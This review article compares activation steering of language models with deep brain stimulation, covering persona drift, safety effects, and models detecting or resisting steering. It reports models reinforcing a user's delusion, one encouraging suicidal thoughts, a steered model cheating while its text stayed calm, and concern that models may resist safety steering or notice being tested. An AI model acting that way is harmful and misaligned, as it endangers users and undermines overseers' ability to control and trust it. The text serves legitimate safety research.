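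The Assistant Axis is the average activation for default answers minus the average of all the role vectors, which come from answers fully in character. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and the role vectors were (4, 2) for a tutor, (−1, 1) for a ghost and (0, 3) for a pirate. Their average is (1, 2). If default answers average (5, 2), the difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The dot product with this axis is then 5 for the default persona, 4 for the tutor, 0 for the pirate and −1 for the ghost.

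An axis computed like this puts the default persona towards one end by construction. The leading direction among the roles is more informative because the researchers found it without using the default answers. It points much the same way as the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The axis still leaves out a lot. All the role directions together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line can capture everything about the Assistant persona, and expect their list of roles is incomplete.

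### Steering away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects what a model says it is. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as researcher, lawyer and debugger, which unsteered models usually played while still identifying themselves as AI. They assigned a role, asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and steered the model away from the Assistant end at increasing strengths, scaled to the average norm of the residual stream.

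All three models gave up the Assistant identity more often as the strength rose, but they replaced it with different things.

| Model | Typical identity when steered away | At the highest strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and non-human about equally often | Mystical and poetic |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly non-human, often with a software-like name | Mystical and poetic |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human, with an invented life history | Often still human, sometimes mystical |

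For example, unsteered Qwen gave its real name when the researchers told it to be a debugger. With steering, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience, and with stronger steering it claimed to be "C-17", who prayed to the god of the code. As an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In the role of a judge, Gemma said it was the gavel. Llama often gave itself a human name even without steering, but admitted to being a language model when asked directly. When steered, it denied this and insisted it was an engineer.

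This is good evidence that the axis influences self-description, because the prompts stayed the same and only the steering strength changed. However, every prompt assigned a role, so the experiment shows that steering made models adopt a role they had already been given. It doesn't show whether a steered model with no role would invent a new identity.

The mystical style is harder to explain. Lu and colleagues suggest it reflects the average persona at the far end of the axis. Steering in that direction pushes the model towards a mixture of hundreds of characters, many of them ghosts, prophets and bards. The style might also be an early stage of the breakdown that strong steering usually causes, although the judge had a separate category for nonsensical answers.

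Steering along the axis also affected safety. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, such as a violent extremist, and then made a harmful request. Without steering, 65 to 89% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when the model received the harmful request alone. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers. The models seldom refused outright and more often offered a harmless alternative, such as organising a boycott instead of damaging property. Steering away from the Assistant end slightly raised the success rate. A researcher who used this axis only to make a model more playful could also weaken its safeguards.

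### Movement during a conversation

A model can also move along the axis when nobody steers it. Lu and colleagues had another AI model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and they repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

The readings stayed within the normal range for the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

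In longer conversations, such movement sometimes accompanied dangerous answers. One simulated user became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, cautious at first, told the user "You're not losing touch with reality" and called them a pioneer. In another conversation, Llama formed what it described as a special relationship with a distressed user and eventually encouraged their suicidal thoughts.

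To test how much the user's latest message determined the model's position, the researchers converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next answer. The message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous answer. Answers tended to be near the Assistant end after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

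Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If so, "drift" is a slightly misleading word, since the model would be responding to each message more than moving away gradually. In one of their conversations that fits this well, a user first told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

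The two percentages cannot settle the matter, though. Suppose that every message about feelings produces a reading near 3 and every message about code a reading near 9. The latest message would then predict the reading very well, because the reading depends on the subject. But most messages follow others on the same subject, so the reading would barely change from one answer to the next, and most of that change would be noise that the message could not predict. A slow slide over 15 turns could produce similar figures, because a message late in a troubled conversation differs from an early one and reflects what came before it.

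The model also influenced the user, because the simulated user wrote each message in reply to it. A model that became more intimate would therefore have received more intimate messages. A cleaner test would put an identical final message after a coding conversation and after a therapy-like one. If the reading depends mostly on the latest message, it should be nearly the same in both cases.

### Position and harmful answers

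To test whether distance from the Assistant end is associated with harm, Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question. In the second, they asked a harmful question, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. They tried 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening turns.

A model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position explained only 15 to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. An angel and a demon lay at a similar distance, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

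This correlation does not show that moving along the axis caused the harm. The role prompt affected both, since telling the model to be a demon lowers the reading and also encourages wicked answers. The experiment also did not include any natural drift, because the opening turn always assigned the model a role. The steering test is better evidence of cause, because harmful answers fell when the position changed and the prompt stayed the same. For natural conversations, the best evidence comes from replaying a few of them with activation capping, which stops the reading from falling below a set level and prevented the dangerous answers.

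The conversations were also artificial, since AI models played nearly all the users. The three models tested were open models with no training in extended reasoning, and the stronger models that most people use may hold their persona better or worse.

### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the finding that coding keeps a model in its default persona. It draws on 57 real work sessions collected from 29 volunteers. Most were software projects with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the longest sessions ran to thousands of steps.

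The researchers copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched a standard assistant style. A model might say that it had no preferences after filler, but name Python and explain why after a real session.

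Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations using one session with 9,643 steps. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after filler. Among the models tested at all 12 points in the session, this gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

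The question was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the earlier text. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. A transcript from an unrelated session had about the same effect as the real one, so the cause seems to be working text in general, not the history of a particular session.

These results may be consistent with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations while the model was answering questions about code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal, and a model could stay close to its default persona on the task while answering such questions differently. In their experiments, steering along one axis did not reproduce the change in scores, which suggests that the two studies measured different things.

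The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across the whole collection, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but other judges disagreed even about its sign. The scoring also assumes that a proper assistant denies having preferences, so a developer who wants a model to answer questions about its preferences directly would not regard the change as a fault. In the test of 23 models, every model continued a transcript that Claude had written, so some may have been imitating Claude's style.

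### Effects that outlast steering

Researchers use "drift" for changes with different causes. Golden Gate Claude's changed self-description depended on steering, whereas Lu and colleagues' unsteered models changed their behaviour in response to a conversation. The two causes may also combine, because text generated under steering stays in the conversation. After ten turns as Alex Carter, a model may continue in the same character even with the steering off.

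The experiment with coding sessions is the closest evidence that this could happen, since earlier text changed how models answered an unrelated question. A small amount of text can also have the opposite effect. When Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, the scores returned almost to the maximum. On a separate test of whether models kept to a required output format, an exchange that did not mention the persona worked equally well, so the interruption itself may account for much of the effect.

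A direct test would steer a model for several turns, switch the steering off, and compare its answers with those of a copy that had held the same conversation without steering. To save time, a language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed. Values computed under steering would stay in this store and keep influencing new tokens after the steering was switched off, so the test could not separate their influence from that of the text. Researchers can prevent this by clearing the store and having the unsteered model reprocess the whole conversation.

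When mania continues after deep brain stimulation stops, clinicians can only treat the symptoms and wait. A developer can delete the text a model wrote while steered, or start a new conversation, provided someone notices that the text is the problem.

### Whether the default persona is an identity

Identity drift assumes that a model has an identity to drift from. One objection is that the assistant is only a loosely sketched fictional character. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist made this argument in 2025, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises it. On this view, training never defines the assistant coherently, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. A change of persona would then be more like improvising an incomplete character than losing an established one.

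Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from two trained assistants and used it to steer the pretrained versions of the same models. When a pretrained model completed "My job is to", steering towards the Assistant end produced more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

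The default persona also varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed an assistant direction in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English direction ranged from 0.378 to 0.911. In languages with less training text, the model's default state was further from the helpful end. Steering against a language's own direction strengthened persona-based jailbreaks more than steering against the English one. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the assistant, so a test for persona drift in English may be of little use for detecting drift in the same model in another language.

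The opposing view is that something stable persists beneath the roles. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma 3 4B's default answers, its answers in the roles of a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and its stories about other characters. Many features associated with the default assistant stayed active in the roles. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers, even when the model played the dog. The features for the assistant's traits were almost entirely absent in story characters.

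A role therefore seems to add something to the assistant without replacing it. Part of what it adds is what Danilov and colleagues call "immersive simulation mode", in which the model writes as the character instead of describing how it would play the character. One of the features involved was active in 4.3% of default answers, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In some of these answers, the assistant became theatrical without being asked to play a role, and suppressing the feature restored its usual manner.

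This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations move models away from the Assistant. It also suggests that the assistant may still be present when a model scores low on their axis. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered the immersive mode at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved into it gradually, so the change can be abrupt or a real drift. However, the main evidence comes from one small model and four invented roles, and larger models may organise their personas differently.

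Whether steering changes a model's identity depends partly on what identity means. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so in the most obvious sense the steered model is still the same one. It has no life story like a patient's, and Qwen's claim to have been born in São Paulo would fail Schechtman's requirement that such a story fit the facts. But a model does have characteristic traits, and users rely on them. Neither side of the debate denies this, and it is reason enough to measure changes in those traits. Ding and colleagues, for instance, measure changes in how a model answers without assuming that it has a lasting self.

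Traits and self-description can also change separately. Golden Gate Claude described itself as a bridge but still gave advice and wrote stories. In the long coding sessions, models' answers to questions about their identity stayed much the same while their stated preferences changed. Asking "Who are you?" would detect the first change but miss the second, so a test for identity drift has to measure the model's behavior as well as its self-description.

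## Self-reports: whether patients and models notice and resist the change

Asking patients or models about themselves is the easiest way to look for off-target effects, but it works only if they detect and report a change. In deep brain stimulation, researchers can compare patients' answers with those of the people they live with.

### Patients and their relatives

Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023), in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, assessed 48 Parkinson's patients before and about 16 months after STN surgery. Before surgery, patients, caregivers and clinicians rated the patients' personality and speech similarly. After surgery, relatives' ratings of the patients had worsened by a total of 11.7 points on a questionnaire covering apathy, disinhibition and planning, while the patients' self-ratings had worsened by 3.7. The gap between the two was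 significant, although the change in the relatives' ratings fell just short of significance.

The result for speech is less clear. Patients' ratings of how well others could understand them fell by 0.56 points on a six-point scale. Clinicians' ratings fell by 0.33 and caregivers' by 0.83, so patients may have noticed this change about as much as anyone else.

Relatives may also notice impulsivity sooner than patients do. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave the same questionnaire to 20 patients and 17 close relatives. Three months after surgery, the relatives thought the patients acted with less forethought, while the patients reported no change. But the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly in a direct comparison, and the study tested many scales without correcting for multiple comparisons. At one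 year, Pham, Skogseid and colleagues (2021), in *Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, found that the relatives' ratings were still 1.9 points worse than before surgery, but the difference was no longer significant. The patients did notice some change, since they rated themselves as less persistent on another questionnaire at both times.

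Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) ran the study whose yes-or-no question de Haan and colleagues criticised. In it, 6 of 27 patients and 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed. The samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance. The study also found that standard questionnaires did not adequately reflect the changes people described.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 DBS patients and their relatives how the patient's personality had changed, often looking back over several years. Patients and relatives mostly agreed; for example, 12 patients and 13 relatives thought the patient had become less outgoing. The exception was agreeableness, which eight patients thought had increased and seven relatives thought had decreased (the paper's abstract gives four relatives). Relatives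 may be better placed to judge this trait because it concerns how a person treats others.

Other studies found closer agreement, including Merner and colleagues' work on the traits patients feared losing. *Triple perspective* (2025) found that 25 patients, their caregivers and their neurologists agreed moderately to well on how much the patients had improved six months after surgery. But the researchers asked about benefits, which people may agree on more easily than a loss of tact.

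Parkinson's disease may itself reduce insight, so a gap between patients' and relatives' reports does not have to come from stimulation. In *Unawareness of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, 67 people with the disease scored their own apathy at 23.5 on average, while caregivers scored it at 28.1. Levy and colleagues' patients agreed with their families before surgery, which counts against the disease as the whole explanation, but their disease had about another 16 months to progress.

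### Changes that feel good

Patients can also describe a change accurately and still want more of it. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tested settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, he rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

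They agreed on 3 volts, which gave fairly normal levels of both. The next day the man asked for a higher setting so that he could be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man later stopped coming to his check-ups. His ratings had helped to find a suitable dose, even though his own preference was a poor guide to it.

Other patients have enjoyed the effect too. An earlier report from de Haan's team, *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, describes interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had been hypomanic for about two days after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much.

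Nautilus also describes a 1986 case of a woman with chronic pain who could control the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used. She sought help only when her family pressured her.

A second informant, usually a spouse, can report changes that the patient has not noticed or does not mind. *Disambiguating the Psychiatric Sequelae of Parkinson's Disease* describes a 66-year-old man who reported having more energy after STN surgery. His daughter said it was like having a teenage boy in the house. The clinic asked him and his family to watch his behaviour and report any concerns immediately. About two months later, his wife reported that he was angry and acting out. Clinicians moved the stimulation on the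 left to a higher contact, and two days later he said the anger had gone.

A year later the same man became paranoid and reckless, and his family hid his guns. This time nobody had recently reprogrammed the device, and he began to improve before anyone adjusted it. His doctors attributed the episode mainly to job loss, conflict at home, heavy drinking and his advancing disease. To work out why a patient has changed, clinicians need a record of the settings as well as reports of the change. Relatives can provide such reports, but Wilt and colleagues found that most studies of personality after DBS relied on patients' reports alone. Relatives also have their own interests. Adrian's wife, for example, regretted changes that he welcomed.

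### Whether models notice steering

The best-known test of whether a model can notice steering is Jack Lindsey's 2025 concept-injection experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey computed a steering vector for a concept, told a Claude model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. He added the vector in only some of the trials. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The model did not detect vectors that were too weak, and with vectors that were too strong, the concept took over the answer or the text became garbled.

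Steering could cause such a report without the model recognising anything. A vector for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely, so a model that has already said yes will probably name the right concept. The "yes" is more informative than the name, but the disturbance might make the model agree with any question. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer is normally no, and injection did not make the model say yes more often. This rules out a general tendency to agree, but the vector might still trigger talk of strange thoughts in particular. For monitoring, this question matters less than reliability, and self-reports that miss four cases in five are unreliable.

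Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tried to train the ability. They first worked out how well an ideal detector could do if ordinary activations follow a bell curve with covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction:

signal-to-noise ratio = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

A push is easier to detect if it is strong or if activations normally vary little in its direction. Suppose v has length one and α is 4. If activations along v normally have a standard deviation of 1, the push is four standard deviations, and if they have a standard deviation of 4, it is one. In theory this creates a trade-off for methods such as COAST, which favor changes in directions that the model uses little, because a push may be easiest to detect in those directions.

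They then fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, they added a concept's vector at the last token of the prompt and trained the model to name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the one they had added. In the rest, they added random noise or nothing. They tested the models on 121 new concepts.

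Before training, the models detected between 0 and 8% of injected concepts. After training, they detected between 43.3% and 95.5%. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also named the concept in 71.2% of trials. No model gave a false alarm when the researchers had injected nothing. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none of the injections at strengths below 1 and more than 90% at a strength of 2.

The trained models detected steering at least 64% of the time when a method's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with those used in training, but less than 10% of the time for other methods. A model trained this way could therefore miss an unfamiliar form of steering entirely. The fine-tuning also lowered Gemma's scores from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school maths problems, although slightly weakening it recovered some of the loss.

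### Noticing without resisting

Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions and counted how often they gave the intended wrong answer.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered wrong answers, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
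| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after fine-tuning, partly because strong steering had made the original models too incoherent to give a usable answer, whereas the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave wrong answers. The size of the increase does not match how well each model detects steering, since Qwen 2.5 7B detects it well and changed least. Gemma changed most and also had the largest loss of general ability, which suggests that damage from fine-tuning contributed.

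A test with harmful requests supports the same conclusion. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of them before detection training and 23% after. With steering towards compliance, the trained model complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original, but most of that gap was already present without steering.

### Models that correct themselves

Some models resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them at every token with a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the subject. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, for example, how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained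 probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

A judge model split each answer wherever the model being tested openly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of answers. That second figure was under 1% for the four smaller models. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers generated without steering. The measure counts only explicit corrections, so it misses cases where a model returns to the subject without saying so.

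When instructed to stop and return to the subject after noticing a digression, Llama-3.3-70B successfully corrected itself 14.8% of the time, up from 3.8% without the instruction. It restarted much more often, but about half of the restarts succeeded either way. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts, but they were no more likely to succeed.

A restart might mean that the model monitors its internal state, or only that it is responding to the off-topic text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having an unsteered copy of the model continue the openings of steered answers. The copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% for the steered model. The text alone is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes restarts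 rarer and less successful.

The recovery after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. On-topic text might itself keep the model on topic. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model an ordinary on-topic opening of the same length as the corrected text, then scored what followed in 447 episodes using a separate relevance score.

| What the steered model had to work with | Average relevance |
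|---|---|
| No opening text | 8.7 |
| An on-topic opening from an unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Its own correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may be more helpful context than ordinary text, or that correcting itself engages other internal mechanisms. Selection may also contribute. If they chose only episodes in which the correction succeeded, as their definition of resistance implies, the last row contains only successes, while the row above it includes continuations that failed.

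Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to its resistance. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these to zero reduced successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features of similar activity did not reduce them. Most of the resistance remained, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

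### Consequences for monitoring and control

A developer cannot rely on a steered model to report the steering. Models that haven't been trained to detect steering usually miss it, and trained ones recognise only familiar vectors. A model that openly restarts its answer gives a useful warning, but even Llama-3.3-70B did this in fewer than one answer in ten. Raters who compare answers blind can take the role that a spouse plays for a patient, but they need to check the model's actions as well as its words, because Sofroniew and colleagues' model cheated under "desperate" steering while its text stayed calm.

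Anthropic has run safety tests that suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Detection could also undermine tests of this kind, because a model that noticed the intervention could take it as a sign that researchers were studying it.

McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model able to correct harmful steering may also correct steering meant to make it safer, because it cannot distinguish the two, though they did not test safety steering. Their controls suggest that the risk depends on how visibly steering changes the output. Steering towards body positions produces text that obviously doesn't fit the question, but a model steered towards calm or honesty can stay on topic and so may be less likely to restart its answer.

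### Whether steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay from 2026, predicts that models will become more resistant to steering. Steering works only when it is too strong for the model to recover from but not so strong that the model loses its abilities. If better models can recover from stronger steering, the essay argues, this range will shrink to nothing. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people can usually ignore, and strong steering to a delusion, which makes them less capable.

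In the essay's own test, Gemma 3 models of different sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while being steered with a vector equal to the difference between "owl" and "hawk". Steering could make smaller models answer "owl" while they still solved simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two further questions, tried on the three smallest models, also showed a narrower range in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues cite similar evidence from Ali and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive activation addition became less effective as Llama 2 models grew.

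The bird test only weakly supports a general forecast because it used one simple method on a few facts. The essay's author also suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make facts unusually hard to override. Bas and Novak similarly argued that steering is better at strengthening dispositions than at supplying facts. A commenter on the essay reported no clear limit with a different method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

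Evidence from other models also counts against the idea that steering will soon stop working. Wu and colleagues' calibrated tests showed no significant trend with model size across the Qwen3 family. Weak steering sharply increased cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering still changed the behaviour of the more capable Mythos Preview. But neither Claude result shows how wide the useful range was, so that range could be narrowing even while steering still works.

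Better methods may keep that range open. The essay acknowledges this but points out that developers would then depend on finding a new method each time the old one failed. They could at least anticipate the failure by measuring, in each new model, the strength at which a safety vector starts to work and the strength at which the model's abilities decline.

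## Trials of adaptive deep brain stimulation

Conventional deep brain stimulation is open-loop. Between adjustments, the device delivers the same amplitude whether the patient is asleep, walking or waiting for the next dose of medication to work. Adaptive stimulation is closed-loop, meaning that the implant measures a control signal and automatically adjusts the amplitude in response. This should reduce side effects by limiting high amplitudes to times when the patient needs them, but the benefit depends on how well the signal reflects that need.

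### How the loop works

The lead that delivers the current can also record the electrical activity of the nerve cells around it. In Parkinson's disease, rhythmic activity in the beta band, about 13 to 30 cycles per second, grows stronger when the patient is slow and stiff and weakens when medication or stimulation relieves these symptoms. The implant calculates the strength of this rhythm, called beta power, and compares it with a threshold. It then raises or lowers the amplitude of the current within limits the clinician has set.

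*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes two modes of adaptive stimulation. In single-threshold mode, the amplitude goes to its upper limit when beta power is above the threshold and to its lower limit when beta power is below it. Each change takes a quarter of a second, fast enough to cut short a burst of beta activity. Dual-threshold mode raises the amplitude when beta power is above an upper threshold, lowers it when beta power is below a lower one, and holds it steady in between. A rise takes 2.5 minutes and a fall takes 5, so this mode follows slower changes, such as medication wearing off.

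In the invented example below, the amplitude can vary between 2 and 3 mA. The single threshold is 100, and the dual thresholds are 80 and 120. In dual-threshold mode, the amplitude starts at 2.4 mA and can rise by 0.4 mA or fall by 0.2 mA per minute.

| Minute | Beta power (invented data) | Single threshold, mA | Dual threshold, mA at end of minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 130 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
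| 3 | 110 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 95 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 70 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

In minute 4, a small dip in beta power takes the single-threshold amplitude from its maximum to its minimum, while the dual-threshold amplitude does not change. The example leaves out the feedback in a real loop, where stimulation lowers beta power and so affects the next reading.

Some early systems could reduce the amplitude to zero, and symptoms sometimes returned. Clinicians now usually choose a lower limit that still gives acceptable relief, which can leave little room for adaptation. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight patients in Berlin. In the six who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the upper and lower limits were only 0.58 mA apart on average.

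### ADAPT-PD

ADAPT-PD, the largest trial of adaptive stimulation so far, tested an implant made by its sponsor, Medtronic. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results. The trial enrolled 68 patients already stable on continuous stimulation, 51 with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and 17 in the globus pallidus internus. Twenty-three left before the main evaluation, many because they did not meet the screening criteria, which included a usable signal.

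Patients first spent 30 days on their usual continuous settings. Clinicians then had up to 60 days to adjust the two adaptive modes. Thirty patients tolerated both modes and used each at home for 30 days, in random order. Another 15 tolerated only one mode and used that. The 30 patients did not know which adaptive mode was active, but everyone knew whether they were on adaptive or continuous stimulation, which was the more important comparison.

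The main outcome was "good time", meaning hours in which symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour for at least three days. A mode succeeded if, for at least half the patients, good time fell by no more than a set limit compared with continuous stimulation. The original limit was one standard deviation, and the researchers later added a limit of two hours a day. With the revised limit, 91% of patients met the goal in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode.

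This test is lenient because a patient who lost an hour and a half of good time every day would still count as a success. The average changes are more informative. The table combines results from Bronte-Stewart's *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, and *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026).

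| Compared with continuous stimulation | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Average change in good time per day | +1.4 hours | +0.6 hours |
| Standard deviation of the change | 3.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Patients with more good time | 22 | 13 |
| Patients with less good time | 13 | 16 |
| Average change in stimulation energy | −13% | −15% |

The average gain in good time in dual-threshold mode was statistically significant, but about a third of patients lost good time. In single-threshold mode, more patients lost good time than gained it, even though the average rose.

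Even the average gain may not come from adaptation. The continuous phase always came first, and clinicians then spent weeks adjusting the adaptive settings. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that readjusting continuous stimulation can probably bring gains of a similar size, although the data are limited. Patients who knew they were trying a new technology may also have filled in their diaries more favourably. A fairer trial would give both kinds of stimulation the same amount of adjustment and hide which one was active. Medtronic acknowledges that it cannot conclude adaptive stimulation is superior.

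The energy savings were also much smaller than the roughly 55% that Koeglsperger and colleagues cite from a pooled analysis of 19 small studies. Measuring the signal uses power too. Median battery life improved by 5% a year in dual-threshold mode but fell by 4% a year in single-threshold mode.

Parkinson's News Today's *In Parkinson’s, adaptive DBS better than standard DBS procedure* describes a smaller, blinded trial comparing adaptive and continuous stimulation. All four patients, all men, spent less of their time with their most bothersome symptom on adaptive stimulation. The adaptive system used a gamma-band rhythm instead of the slower beta rhythm. This trial is better evidence that adaptation itself can help, but four patients are too few to show how often it does.

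### Why patients preferred it anyway

After the evaluation, 44 of the 45 patients in ADAPT-PD chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred it even though continuous stimulation gave them more good time. They suggest these patients may have valued something the diary did not measure, such as more predictable symptoms, fewer side effects at particular times of day, or a greater sense of control.

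Expectation is another possible explanation, since patients knew what they were choosing. The diaries also covered only a few days, so some of the apparent losses may have been chance variation. Nearly all the patients made the same choice, so it does little to distinguish those who benefited from those who did not.

A change in mood could also have influenced preferences, as it did for the patients in earlier sections who enjoyed being hypomanic. ADAPT-PD provides no direct evidence of this, but the trial was not well designed to detect it. The additional outcomes Medtronic lists cover movement, voice, sleep, quality of life and satisfaction. Quality-of-life questionnaires include a few questions about mood, but the list has no dedicated scale for mania, impulsivity or personality.

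### What beta power misses

Some patients have no usable beta signal. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD looked for a sufficiently strong peak between 8 and 30 cycles per second, a range that extends below the beta band. Among patients on medication, 85% had such a peak on at least one side of the brain and 65% had one on both sides. These figures may be too high, because some centres checked for a signal before enrolling patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite a study that used recordings made during surgery and found beta activity on both sides in only 47% of 91 patients, although the operation can temporarily weaken the rhythm.

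Even when the signal is present, it explains only 17 to 20% of the variation between patients in the severity of movement symptoms. It could still be useful for controlling treatment, because the implant has to track changes within one patient rather than differences between patients. In this invented example, each patient is measured once when medication is working and once after it has worn off.

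| Patient (invented data) | Beta power, medication working → worn off | Symptom score, medication working → worn off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 20 | 20 → 40 |
| B | 50 → 60 | 15 → 35 |
| C | 90 → 100 | 20 → 40 |

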